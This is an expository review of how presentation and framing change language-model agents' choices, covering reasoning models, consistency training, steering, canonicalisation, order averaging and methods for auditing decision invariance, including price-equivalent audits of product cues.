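The same gamble can be described by its odds, such as "a 70% chance of $100", or by its past payoffs, such as a list of 20 with 15 of $100 and 5 of nothing. Ge and colleagues call the resulting difference in models' behaviour the description-history gap. It resembles a known difference in people, who choose differently when they learn about a gamble from experience than when they read a description of it.

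All the widely used models chose less like *economicus* when they saw histories. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. Most open-weight models, including the reasoning ones, also changed a great deal. People, by contrast, chose more like *economicus* when they saw histories.

A history is not equivalent to a statement of the odds, because nobody can recover the exact odds from it. In the example above, the $100 payoff appears 75% of the time instead of 70%. Such sampling error matters most for the first pair of gambles. If each history contains 20 independent draws, the difference between the two average payoffs has a standard error of about 15, while the true difference is 0.36. The worse gamble would therefore have the higher average almost half the time.

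Misleading samples can't explain the whole gap, since models of both kinds saw the same sort of histories and reasoning models from the large developers did much better. Conversational models from the same developers chose more like *economicus* with 100 past payoffs than with 20. Longer lists contain better evidence, so we would expect this if the models made some use of that evidence. This result also makes it unlikely that the lists were too long for them.

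### Training in mathematical reasoning

Ge and colleagues looked for the source of the difference by comparing open-weight models from the same family, one trained to follow instructions and the other trained for mathematical reasoning. They fitted a formula to each model's choices in which the probability of taking option A is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B)))).

Here u is the fitted value of an option and β is the model's decisiveness. When β is close to 0, the model chooses almost at random, and when β is high, it nearly always takes the option with the higher value. The researchers estimated β separately for gains and losses, restricting it to values between 0.01 and 1,000. The table gives their estimates for gambles with stated odds.

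| Family | Instruction model, gains | Instruction model, losses | Reasoning model, gains | Reasoning model, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3 30B | 56 | 0.01 | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 215 | 121 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The reasoning version was more decisive in every family, and its choices were closer to those of *economicus*. Several estimates are at one of the limits, so their exact size means little. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two kinds of model.

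The Olmo models complicate this conclusion. According to the paper's appendix, the developers built the instruction version of Olmo 3 7B from a model that had already completed the first stage of reasoning training. That stage therefore can't have been enough to make the finished model behave like a reasoning model. Later training may have weakened its effect, or the model may need to write out its reasoning before each answer. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because reasoning models differ from instruction models both in their training and in how much they write before they choose.

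Ge and colleagues asked models to answer with a letter alone, a letter and a one-sentence explanation, or a letter and a brief mathematical explanation. Most models were closest to *economicus* with the one-sentence explanation, and conversational models often did worse when asked for mathematics. But the prompt asked for "'A' or 'B' plus" the explanation, so a model could choose first and justify its choice afterwards. The results therefore don't settle whether reasoning first prevents presentation from changing the choice.

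### Reasoning models that still changed their advice

Reasoning models look less reliable in other studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the steady reasoning models in the gambling study, but switching between gain and loss wording changed 32.6% of its recommendations in FRAMEBENCH-HPS, the set of requests for personal advice. GPT-5 also changed more of its advice than the conversational GPT-4.1-mini did. Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and the wording moved Gemini's rating by an average of 1.57 points, the most of any model.

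The difference between the tasks may explain this. A model can work out which gamble has the higher expected value, but most FRAMEBENCH-HPS scenarios don't fully specify what the user wants or stands to gain. In the startup example, the user is thinking of investing $8,000 of savings, with a 60% chance of a good result. If success returns $16,000 and failure returns nothing, the expected value is 0.6 × $16,000 = $9,600, more than the $8,000 invested. If success returns $12,000, it is only $7,200. The user may also need the savings for rent. A model has to make assumptions about these missing details, and the wording may influence what it assumes.

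Reasoning seems to help most when the payoffs determine the answer, and less when good advice depends on unstated preferences. This is an inference from separate studies, which also used different prompts and measures of framing. A direct test would add full payoffs and a clear goal to the FRAMEBENCH-HPS scenarios and check whether reasoning models then give the same advice under both wordings.

Some results fit the inference. On questions with right answers, a little reasoning made GPT-6 Luna far more consistent across tables and plots of the same spectrum. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on nine scenarios in which rules determined the decision. Adding an emotional story shifted the outcomes by an average of −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.3 to 6.5), which is compatible with no effect. The paper concludes that reasoning did not change the models'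 sensitivity to such stories, so clear rules may have kept the decisions stable even without reasoning. About a fifth of the 720 planned answers are missing from the analysis.

### Does more reasoning reduce the effect?

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether models become less biased when they reason for longer. The test used 30 workplace decisions, five for each of six biases, including framing. Each decision had a plain version and a version designed to trigger the bias. Seven models from four families gave 12,350 answers in total, each on a 7-point or 11-point scale.

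Kraishan calculated the bias as

s = k(μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1),

where μ_T and μ_C are the average answers to the altered and plain versions, n is the number of points on the scale, and k is +1 or −1 so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction expected of people. A shift of two points on a seven-point scale gives 2/6, or about 0.33.

Reasoning models were no less biased than the comparison models. Their average shift, ignoring direction, was 0.03 larger (95% interval −0.01 to 0.07). Kraishan could switch reasoning on and off in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which avoids comparing models with different training. GPT-5.1's average shift was 0.24 without reasoning and 0.30 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

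GPT-5.1 used only about 117 tokens of reasoning per answer, however high the limit, so its results don't show whether long deliberation reduces the bias. DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 typically used well over 1,000 tokens, and their bias did not reliably fall as they used more. Both GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 had been steady in Ge and colleagues' gambles, which again suggests that the type of decision matters.

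Framing shifted the answers by an average of 0.34, but in the opposite direction to the one expected of people. A test for only the human pattern would have missed this. Five framing problems are too few to show how general the reversal is. Kraishan also cites Knipper and colleagues, who found that the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 were more resistant to framing than other models.

Reasoning may even make a model more susceptible to irrelevant wording. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026), Qwen3's choices changed more in response to emotional content when its reasoning mode was on, and they changed more often when its reasoning was longer. Longer reasoning may not have caused the changes, because harder decisions may both need more reasoning and be easier to sway. In the online grocery shop, high reasoning made agents only slightly less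 likely to keep the default.

### Step-by-step prompts

Prompting an ordinary model to reason before it answers differs from training it to do so, and the results are mixed. When Hwang and colleagues asked their three small models for a rationale before the decision, the new wordings flipped more decisions. In Mistral, the share of decisions that stayed the same with little change in probability fell from 65% to 26%.

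Ong had better results in the prisoner's dilemma when models were shown unrelated pictures of kind or aggressive people. One prompt asked only for an answer. The other told the model to "think step by step, using Theory of Mind and planning ahead", where theory of mind means working out what the other player is thinking. Ong tried the second prompt on three open models, with about 30 images of each type and 200 choices per image. The table shows how often the models defected.

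| Model | Kind image, direct answer | Aggressive image, direct answer | Kind image, step by step | Aggressive image, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 29.8% | 38.4% | 57.3% | 59.6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 63.2% | 73.3% | 80.5% | 81.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 79.4% | 79.5% | 71.2% | 67.9% |

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect of the images from about 9 percentage points to 2 for Qwen and from 10 to 1 for Pixtral. This reduction was statistically significant for both models. The remaining effects were not significant, though Qwen's narrowly missed the usual threshold.

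LLaMA had shown no effect without step-by-step reasoning. With it, LLaMA defected slightly less after aggressive images, the opposite of what Ong expected. Ong suggests that reasoning can amplify the effect of an irrelevant image when that effect is initially small. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference between the two types of image was not statistically significant for LLaMA under either prompt.

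The prompt also changed the decisions themselves, and it changed Qwen's more than the images did. Qwen's defection rate rose by 21 to 28 points, depending on the image. Defecting always gives a player a better payoff in this game, so the rise may mean that the payoffs had more influence on Qwen's choices, but LLaMA moved towards cooperation under the same prompt. Ong did not test step-by-step reasoning with the coloured payoff matrices, which a model can't simply disregard because they contain the payoffs.

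## Can an agent be trained to ignore presentation, and should it be?

Training has made models less sensitive to some changes in presentation, but simple software that standardises the input has come closer to removing the effect. An agent should ignore a change in presentation only if it carries no information relevant to the choice. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how often that is true.

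### The case for invariance

Tversky and Kahneman ranked the principles behind the standard theory of rational choice by how hard they are to reject. They put cancellation lowest. This is the rule that a choice shouldn't depend on outcomes that would be the same whatever you chose, and many theorists reject it. They put invariance highest and wrote that all theorists accepted it.

They left it to the decision-maker to judge whether two descriptions are equivalent. If you would agree, on reflection, that both describe the same problem, you should make the same choice under both, even when you don't stop to reflect. A framing effect is therefore hard to defend as a matter of taste, because it violates your own standard.

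One of their examples is a study of lung cancer treatments by McNeil and colleagues. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. Of 100 who have radiation therapy, all survive the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. Among people who read these figures, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the same figures stated as deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

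Someone could reasonably choose either treatment, depending on how they value the next year against the next five. But 90 survivors out of 100 means 10 deaths, and few patients would want their treatment to depend on which number the doctor mentioned.

### What a speaker's wording reveals

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that this account of equivalence is incomplete. Two logically equivalent descriptions can still lead a sensible listener to different conclusions, because the speaker chose one over the other. They call descriptions "information equivalent" only if the speaker's choice between them reveals nothing relevant to the decision.

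In their overview *Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie note that people allocate more money to a research team when they read about its success rate than its failure rate. But speakers are more likely to mention successes when a team is generally impressive, so the wording is a clue to what the speaker thinks of the team.

Suppose half of all teams are strong for their field. A manager describes strong teams by their successes 80% of the time and weak ones 40% of the time. If the manager mentions a team's successes, the probability that it is strong is

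(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 67%.

If the manager mentions the team's failures instead, the probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25%. A listener who gives more money to the first team is using real evidence, even if both teams succeed 60% of the time. If the manager always mentioned successes, the wording would carry no information and the listener should ignore it.

Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same dispute over why people rate ground beef more highly when it is called "75% lean" than when it is called "25% fat". "Lean" may have more pleasant associations, or the label may imply that ground beef is usually less lean than this, which would be a good reason to prefer this beef.

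Sher and McKenzie argue that wording often carries information when it describes a single feature of one thing, such as a team's success rate. They leave open whether it does in choices between a sure outcome and a gamble, such as the disease problem. Their argument gives an agent no reason to trust a seller's wording, because a seller who describes every product in the most flattering way reveals nothing by doing so.

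### Frames that bring out different reasons

Bermúdez (2022), in *Against extensionality*, defends some framing effects on different grounds. He argues that a frame can bring out a reason for a choice that fits the person's own goals. He contrasts, for example, an "I-frame" with a "we-frame" in games. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player who asks "what is best for me?" sees that defecting always earns more. A player who asks "what is best for us?" adds the payoffs together. Cooperating then gives a total of 6 instead of 5 if the other player cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if the other defects.

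Someone who cares about both questions may not have decided how much weight each deserves. Framing the game one way and then the other may help them see what is at stake, and if they change their mind as a result, that isn't necessarily a mistake.

One can accept this and still want invariance. The same outcomes have different values under the two questions, so the questions amount to different payoff tables. Once the person has decided how much the other player's payoff matters, only one table applies, and the choice should no longer depend on the wording.

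If an agent acts for a user who hasn't resolved a conflict between values, it shouldn't resolve that conflict based on the wording of a web page. It could ask the user or follow a priority the user has already stated.

### A default and a sorted list

Defaults are a good test of these arguments because both options remain available whichever one is preselected. *Recommendations implicit in policy defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. People playing the role of policymakers tended to choose the default they personally favoured, and people given a default took it as a recommendation. An employee who keeps a pension plan's default may therefore be following advice from someone who knows more about pensions.

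An agent should give a default as much weight as its source deserves. A default chosen by an employer with a duty to its staff is some evidence that the option is good, but a product preselected by an online shop may just be the most profitable one for the shop. In the earlier grocery experiment, the researchers assigned the defaults, so they contained no information about quality. The agents couldn't have known this, but the user's prompt gave them no reason to trust the shop either.

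The order of a list, as in the mock shop, is evidence about the options only if it reflects something like relevance or popularity. Even then, it is less useful to an agent that can read every entry. Once the agent has compared hotels by price, location and reviews, for example, a search engine's relevance ranking helps only if it also reflects something else, such as how many earlier guests complained.

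An agent that ignored the order of every list would lose the evidence that order can provide. A better solution is to state that evidence in the text. Software could add a field to each hotel, such as "ranked third for relevance by the booking site", and then shuffle the list. The agent could still use the ranking if it trusts the site, and the order of the list would no longer matter.

### Training on a majority vote

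*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train models for consistency without the known answers that most such training needs. The method asks a model the same question in several wordings and formats, takes the majority answer, and trains the model to give that answer to every version.

Suppose a model answers five versions of a yes-or-no question as follows.

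| Version | Probability of "yes" | Answer | Loss if the target is "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.3 | No | 1.20 |

"Yes" has four of the five votes, so it becomes the pseudo-label, an unverified answer that the training treats as correct. If no answer had more than half the votes, the method would skip the question.

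Training then reduces two kinds of loss, which are numbers that measure how far the model is from its target. The loss for the pseudo-label is

L = −(1/V) Σ_v ln p_v(c*),

where V is the number of versions and p_v(c*) is the probability of the pseudo-label c* under version v. In the example, L is the average of the last column, 0.45. Version 5 contributes more than half of it, so training changes the model's response to that version most.

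The alignment loss compares probabilities between versions. The method picks the versions that support the majority most confidently, say the first three, and averages their probabilities, which gives "yes" 0.83. It then measures how far each remaining version is from this average:

D = Σ_a q(a) ln(q(a) / q̄(a)).

Here q(a) is the probability of answer a under a given version, and q̄(a) is its average probability under the confident versions. Version 4 is at a distance of 0.15 from this average, and version 5 is at 0.70. Training pulls both towards the average and also pulls the confident versions closer to one another. The actual method applies the same idea to the answer's tokens and adjusts the strength of the pull.

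Hejabi and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets, with 4 to 15 versions of each question. The tasks included judging whether one sentence follows from another and choosing the best ending for a story. They measured agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen versions of a question get the same answer. If four versions get "yes" and one gets "no", agreement is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4) = 60%. The table shows averages over the 11 datasets for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small and now old model. F1 measures correctness on a scale from 0 to 100.

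| Training | Agreement | Average F1 | Spread of F1 between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 47.5 | 10.0 |
| Swarm distillation | 66.5% | 48.9 | 9.6 |
| Pseudo-label loss only | 78.5% | 55.9 | 7.0 |
| Both losses | 78.5% | 56.5 | 6.7 |

Swarm distillation, an earlier method that pulls all versions towards each other without first finding which answer has the most support, barely changed agreement. The majority vote accounts for almost all of the new method's success, because the pseudo-label loss alone raised agreement as much as both losses together. The alignment loss added about half a point to F1. With both losses, agreement also rose by 14 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

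### Formats that the model has not seen

Training a model on a fixed set of formats is of little use if it learns only those formats, so Hejabi and colleagues tested Qwen on formats it had not been trained on. For one dataset, they trained it on five formats and tested it on five others. For three more datasets, they trained it on five or ten formats and again tested it on five others.

Agreement and F1 on the unseen formats rose in all four datasets, and training on more formats generally helped further. Training on one task's dataset also raised agreement on another's in 64 of 80 combinations, and the average gain across all 80 was 7.5 points.

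The test was fairly mild because the unseen formats came from the same public collection of templates as the training formats. It didn't include typing errors, other languages or deliberately misleading wording. None of the tasks involved payoffs, so it is unclear whether such training would make an agent choose the same gamble whether the options appear in a table or in a sentence.

### Two decision models and the model they came from

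Developers trained the decision models Clef and Kev-27B from Qwen3.8-27B, a text-writing model, so the two can be compared with the original. The training used proper scoring rules, which give a model its best average score when its stated probabilities are accurate. For example, if an answer is right 70% of the time, the model scores best on average by giving it a probability of 70%.

The table shows the percentage of row classifications that changed in the study of tables by Zhang and colleagues.

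| Change to the request | Clef | Kev-27B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical request re-sent) | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Answers in reverse order | 1.6 | 5.9 | 13.6 |
| Answers renamed A, B and so on | 5.5 | 4.9 | 25.5 |
| Answers replaced by synonyms | 7.1 | 5.6 | 24.0 |
| Instructions paraphrased | 7.2 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| At least one of six rewrites of the table | 31.7 | 32.2 | 31.8 |

Both decision models were much steadier than Qwen when the answers were renamed or reordered, but no steadier when the table's format or column order changed. Their robustness to one kind of change therefore didn't carry over to the other.

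Training may account for less of these results than the table suggests. Clef's figure for reversed answers equals its re-send rate because its software sorts the answers first. Kev-27B's figure is better evidence that training had an effect.

The prompts also differed. In row classification, the decision models' prompts described each answer but Qwen's didn't, which may have made a renamed answer harder for Qwen to interpret. When the task was to judge claims about tables, all three models' prompts included descriptions, and the gap was much smaller. Reversing or renaming the answers changed 3% to 6% of Qwen's verdicts and 2% to 4% of Kev-27B's.

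Returning probabilities instead of text isn't enough to make a model robust either. GPT-6 Luna Decisions also returns probabilities, but the order of the answers still affected it strongly. Zhang and colleagues suggest training decision models on rewritten tables, which would target the weakness these models all share.

### Steering a model towards its own values

Hwang and colleagues tried to make models' decisions steadier by anchoring them in values. Their method, VALIGN, changes the prompt and the model's hidden state each time the model makes a decision, without retraining it.

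The prompt tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull and let its core values guide its judgement. The software then adds a direction w to the hidden state h, which the researchers obtained by asking the model what values it uses to make decisions:

h* = h + αw,

where α sets the strength of the push. Finally, it removes the parts of h* that lie along four directions associated with wording about time and vividness:

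h′ = h* − Σ_i (h* · v_i) v_i.

If the hidden state had only two numbers, (3, 4), and the direction to remove was (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4). The model could then no longer use whatever the first number represented.

The table shows how often new wording changed the models' decisions, averaged over the three kinds of wording described in the previous section.

| Model | No remedy | Instruction to evaluate objectively | VALIGN |
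|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 21.1% |

VALIGN helped all three models, though Mistral only a little. The instruction to be objective made the results worse. With two options, the rate would be about 50% if one of the two answers were random, so the instruction may have disrupted the models' decisions in general.

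The prompt alone reduced changes much less than the full method did. In Llama, the prompt reduced them by about 4 percentage points when the researchers combined two kinds of wording, and the full method reduced them by 12 to 18 points.

Steadier decisions were not always more accurate. On conflicts between social roles, VALIGN raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 16.5 points but lowered Llama's by 5 to 14. Mistral's accuracy fell by 18.8 points, to 42.1%, under value-laden wording. On medical triage, accuracy rose slightly or moderately in all three models. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a model's reported values can conflict with what a task requires.

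VALIGN may also remove too much. Urgency is irrelevant when it comes only from the wording, but in a medical emergency it is relevant to the decision. A method that suppresses urgency in the hidden state needs a test of whether the model still treats the more urgent patient first when the patients' conditions really differ.

### Rewriting the input into one standard form

Canonicalisation avoids these difficulties by rewriting the model's input instead of changing the model. It follows Tversky and Kahneman's suggestion to convert every description into a standard form. They pointed out that people do this automatically when they look at things, but not when they make choices. For example, a white plate seen at an angle in dim light still looks round and white.

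Zhang and colleagues tested canonicalisation on 32 scenarios from FRAMEBENCH-HPS, the set of requests for personal advice, using GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rewritten prompts state both probabilities in one sentence, for example a 60% chance of a positive outcome and a 40% chance of no positive outcome. They also tried instructing the models to identify both probabilities and disregard whether the wording was positive or negative.

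| Prompt | Advice that changed between gain and loss wording | Rise in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational, no remedy | 34.2% | 0.36 |
| Instruction to disregard framing | 22.8% | 0.15 |
| Canonicalisation | 6.7% | −0.01 |

The instruction removed only a third of the changes. Telling shopping agents to ignore position also left most of that effect in place.

Canonicalisation turns the gain and loss prompts into the same sentence, so no framing effect can remain. The 6.7% of answers that still differed is close to the 7.1% that differed when the models received an identical conversational prompt again. The experiment therefore shows that models don't need to learn to ignore framing if software can remove the difference first, but it doesn't show that these models learned to do so.

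The standard form could still influence the advice. Zhang and colleagues always put the favourable probability first, and putting the unfavourable one first might make every answer more cautious. Canonicalisation makes the advice consistent without showing which version of it was right.

Training an agent to ignore presentation can also make it miss a useful hint. Someone who writes "there is a 40% chance that this won't work" may be more worried about failure than someone who mentions a 60% chance of success. The trained agent can no longer infer that worry from the wording, so it should ask about it if it matters to the advice.

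Converting complementary percentages is easy, but turning a sales page, a chart or a long email into a standard table is harder. The converter would often be another language model, which could misread a price, leave out a condition or be influenced by the original presentation. Canonicalisation therefore works best when the agent receives structured data from the start.

A fixed format can also improve decisions. When Zhang and colleagues combined each model's answers to five table formats, Macro-F1 rose by 2.0 to 6.4 points for six of the seven models. But for those six, using only the best format other than the original did almost as well or better, with a fifth as many queries. Choosing a good standard format in advance may therefore be better than asking a model about every format.

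### Sorting and averaging over orders

Sorting the options alphabetically is a simple form of canonicalisation. The model receives the same list whatever order the options arrive in, so that order can't affect its choice, though its answers may still vary randomly. This method requires only one request. But a model biased towards the first option will then always be biased towards the one whose name comes first alphabetically, and a seller could exploit this by renaming a product.

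Averaging removes that advantage. Software shows the options in every possible order, records the probability that the model gives each option, and takes the average. For n options,

q(i) = (1/n!) Σ_π p(i | π),

where p(i | π) is the probability of choosing option i when the options appear in order π. The symbol n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1, which is the number of possible orders. Starting with a different order doesn't change the set of orders in the sum, so q(i) stays exactly the same.

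Take the choice between a 70% chance of $100 and a sure $60. Suppose an agent chooses as follows.

| Order | Probability of the gamble | Probability of the sure $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble first | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Sure $60 first | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.40 |

With single requests, the agent would usually take whichever option came first. If the software averages the results instead, it gets 0.60 for the gamble whichever order it received, and it takes the gamble if its rule is to choose the option with the higher average.

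Two options need only two requests, but the number rises quickly.

| Options | Requests for all orders | Requests for rotations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 8 |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 20 |

Rotating the options is an alternative that takes less computation. For three options, the software shows ABC, BCA and CAB, so each option appears once in each position. Rotation alone doesn't guarantee invariance, because starting from ACB would give three different lists. Sorting the options before rotating them solves this, since the software then always produces the same lists. An option's neighbours could still affect its chances of being chosen, because B directly follows A in two of the three lists.

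Another possibility is to average over a random sample of orders. With 100 orders, the standard error of an option's average probability is at most 5 percentage points. That is usually precise enough when one option is clearly ahead, but in a near-tie the top option could still change from one sample to the next.

These guarantees require access to the model's probabilities. If a model returns only its choice, the software has to estimate the probabilities by asking repeatedly. Averaging also can't guarantee invariance to wording, because there is no complete list of equivalent sentences to average over.

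### Why invariance alone is a poor target

An agent that answers "no" to every question is perfectly invariant to presentation. So is one that always declines the bet or always buys the cheapest product, however bad it is. Averaging a model's choice probabilities over both orders of two options can also produce such an agent. If the model always takes the first option, each option's average probability is 50%, regardless of their order or payoffs.

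Training for agreement carries the same risk. Hejabi and colleagues warn that a model can reach high agreement by giving the same answer to every question, so they also report F1. In their results on a task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the trained Qwen model's answers agreed 87% of the time but were poor, with an F1 of only 10. Training had raised agreement by 2 points and lowered F1 by more than 1.

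A majority vote can also reinforce mistakes. When the majority answer is wrong, the method trains the model to give that answer in every format. Before training, Qwen had a clear majority answer for 94% of the validation questions, but those answers had an average F1 of only 59.5.

A test of invariance therefore needs a companion test that changes the payoffs and checks that the choice changes when it should. In the example with the gamble, an experimenter can raise the sure payment from $60 to $100. An agent that wants more money must then take the sure $100 over a 70% chance of the same sum, however much it likes risk. If the sure payment drops to $0, the agent must take the gamble, however cautious it is.

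Sums in between can test both properties at once. As the sure payment rises from $0 to $100, an agent should switch from the gamble to the sure payment once and not switch back. The agent that always answers "no" fails this test because it never switches. A cautious agent might switch at $40 and a bold one at $75, and neither is wrong. But if the same agent switches at $50 when it reads a table and at $65 when it reads a sentence, it isn't invariant to presentation.

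Zhang and colleagues' study of tables has no payoffs, but some of its changes can serve as a rough test of this kind. The researchers either removed the column names or attached them to the wrong values. The table shows the percentage of classifications that changed.

| Change to the row | Clef | Kev-27B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written as JSON, same information | 13.7 | 17.0 | 17.4 |
| Column names attached to the wrong values | 21.1 | 29.0 | 12.2 |
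| Column names removed | 34.3 | 41.4 | 22.6 |

Attaching the names to the wrong values changes what the row means, while rewriting the row as JSON changes only its format. Clef and Kev-27B, the two decision models, changed more decisions when the names were wrong than when the row was in JSON. Qwen did the opposite, although its results on the JSON rewrite alone were similar to theirs.

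## How can an agent's decision invariance be audited?

An auditor can give an agent the same decisions in many equivalent forms and count how often its choice changes. This can expose failures of invariance and put an upper limit on how common they are among the forms tested. It can't prove that the agent's choices would stay the same under every other equivalent form.

### The steps of an audit

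The auditor starts by listing changes in presentation the agent should ignore. For an agent that books flights from a table of fares, these could include turning the table into sentences, reordering its columns and writing $310 as 31,000 cents. The list should also include reordering the flights, unless their order carries information, such as a booking site's ranking. It should exclude adding a "best-seller" badge, because that gives the agent a new cue.

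Next, the auditor checks that each rewrite keeps all the information in the original. If software made the rewrite, a program can rebuild the original and compare every cell, as Zhang and colleagues did in their study of tables. If the rewrite is free prose, someone who hasn't seen the table can rebuild it from the text. Asking a language model whether a text is neutral is less reliable. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) used a language model to screen product descriptions for persuasive wording. It passed a sentence with an environmental message, but that sentence turned out to make an agent accept a higher price.

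The auditor then sends identical requests twice to measure how often the decision changes anyway (the re-send rate), and counterbalances the order and labels of the options. Next, the auditor sends the rewritten requests and compares each decision with the one made on the original request, rather than comparing totals. The auditor counts unreadable answers separately because they may reflect a problem with the software that reads them.

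The table shows invented results for 300 decisions.

| Version of the request | Decisions that changed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identical request re-sent | 6 | 2% |
| Sentences instead of a table | 15 | 5% |
| JSON instead of a table | 12 | 4% |
| Columns reordered | 18 | 6% |
| Cents instead of dollars | 15 | 5% |
| Options reversed | 60 | 20% |
| Average of the five rewrites | 24 | 8% |
| Changed by at least one rewrite | 84 | 28% |

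The average of 8% doesn't show the agent's main weakness, which is its sensitivity to the order of the options. The audit should therefore report the result for the worst rewrite beside the average. The worst of several noisy results tends to look worse than it is, so the auditor should test that rewrite again on new decisions.

An agent that always gives the same answer would pass all of these tests, so the audit also needs the test from the previous section, in which the payoffs change and the choice should change with them.

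### How many decisions are enough?

Suppose that none of the decisions change. If the agent's true flip rate is r, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent decisions is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of r that makes this chance 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of 300 decisions flip, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of decisions gives nearly the same bound. With 30 decisions the bound is about 10%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single flip in 300 decisions raises the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

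The decisions must be independent. Sending an agent six decisions 50 times each produces 300 answers, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle a seventh decision. Each of Buecheler and colleagues' main tests has 1,152 trials but only six pairs of products, so they calculate their margins of error from the six pairs and warn that even these margins may be too narrow.

An agent that answers with some randomness will usually flip at least one decision. In the invented audit above, re-sending changed 6 of the 300 decisions, and switching to sentences changed 15. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 5.9 points if we treat the two counts as separate samples. An audit of 300 decisions is therefore barely large enough to detect an effect of this size.

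### Measuring a cue's effect in money

Counting the choices that a cue changes shows that the cue matters, but not how much someone could lose because of it. In October 2026, Buecheler and colleagues proposed price-equivalent auditing, which measures a cue's effect in money.

The agent sees two products with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, and must recommend one. One description has an extra sentence, the cue. The auditor raises the price of that product in steps, up to 26% above the other, until the agent chooses it only half the time. The price difference at that point is the cue's price equivalent:

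PE = inf{g : S(g) ≤ ½}.

S(g) is the share of trials in which the agent chooses the product with the cue when it costs g percent more, and "inf" means the smallest g that meets the condition. The share is averaged over both positions on the page and over which of the two products carries the cue. If an agent chose the product with the cue 54% of the time at a 12% premium and 30% of the time at an 18% premium, a straight line between the two points would cross 50% at a 13% premium.

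The main audit has 113,472 trials. Seven language models chose between headphones, and GPT-4o, now an old model, also chose between coffee machines. The table shows GPT-4o's results.

| Cue | Chosen at equal prices, headphones | Price equivalent, headphones | Price equivalent, coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 67% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Over 1,000 customers | 70% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
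| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Recommended by audio or coffee experts | 100% | 19.8% | 21.6% |
| Only a few left in stock | 95% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Serial number printed on the housing | 99% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 72% | 22.3% | Over 26% |

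For six of the cues tested on headphones, five of them in this table, GPT-4o chose the option with the cue in at least 95% of trials at equal prices. The cues' price equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. An auditor who looked only at these choice rates would have concluded that a printed serial number sways GPT-4o about as much as an expert recommendation.

Choice rates hide such differences because they can't go above 100%. Suppose a cue adds δ to a product's score and each percentage point of extra price subtracts λ. The probability of choosing the product is then

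1 / (1 + e^(−(δ − λg))).

At equal prices, g is 0, so a cue with δ = 5 wins 99.3% of the time and a cue with δ = 10 wins 99.995% of the time. The 144 trials that Buecheler and colleagues ran at each price are too few to tell these rates apart. But the probability of winning falls to 50% at g = δ/λ, which differs between the cues. If λ is 0.5, the first cue is worth 10% of the price and the second 20%.

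### What GPT-4o would pay for better wording

Most of these cues add information, so accepting a higher price because of them may be reasonable. GPT-4o's choices depended somewhat on the content of the cues. For example, a recommendation from audio experts raised the price it would accept for a coffee machine by only 1.9%.

The sentences about buyers who keep or return a product are different, because both state the same fact. A price equivalent of 22.3% means that GPT-4o would recommend the favourably worded product about half the time even if it cost $29 more than an equally good $130 pair of headphones. Changing how a number was written had no such effect. "25% of shoppers" was worth no more than "1 in 4 shoppers", and a rating of 4.8 out of 5 was worth no more than 9.6 out of 10.

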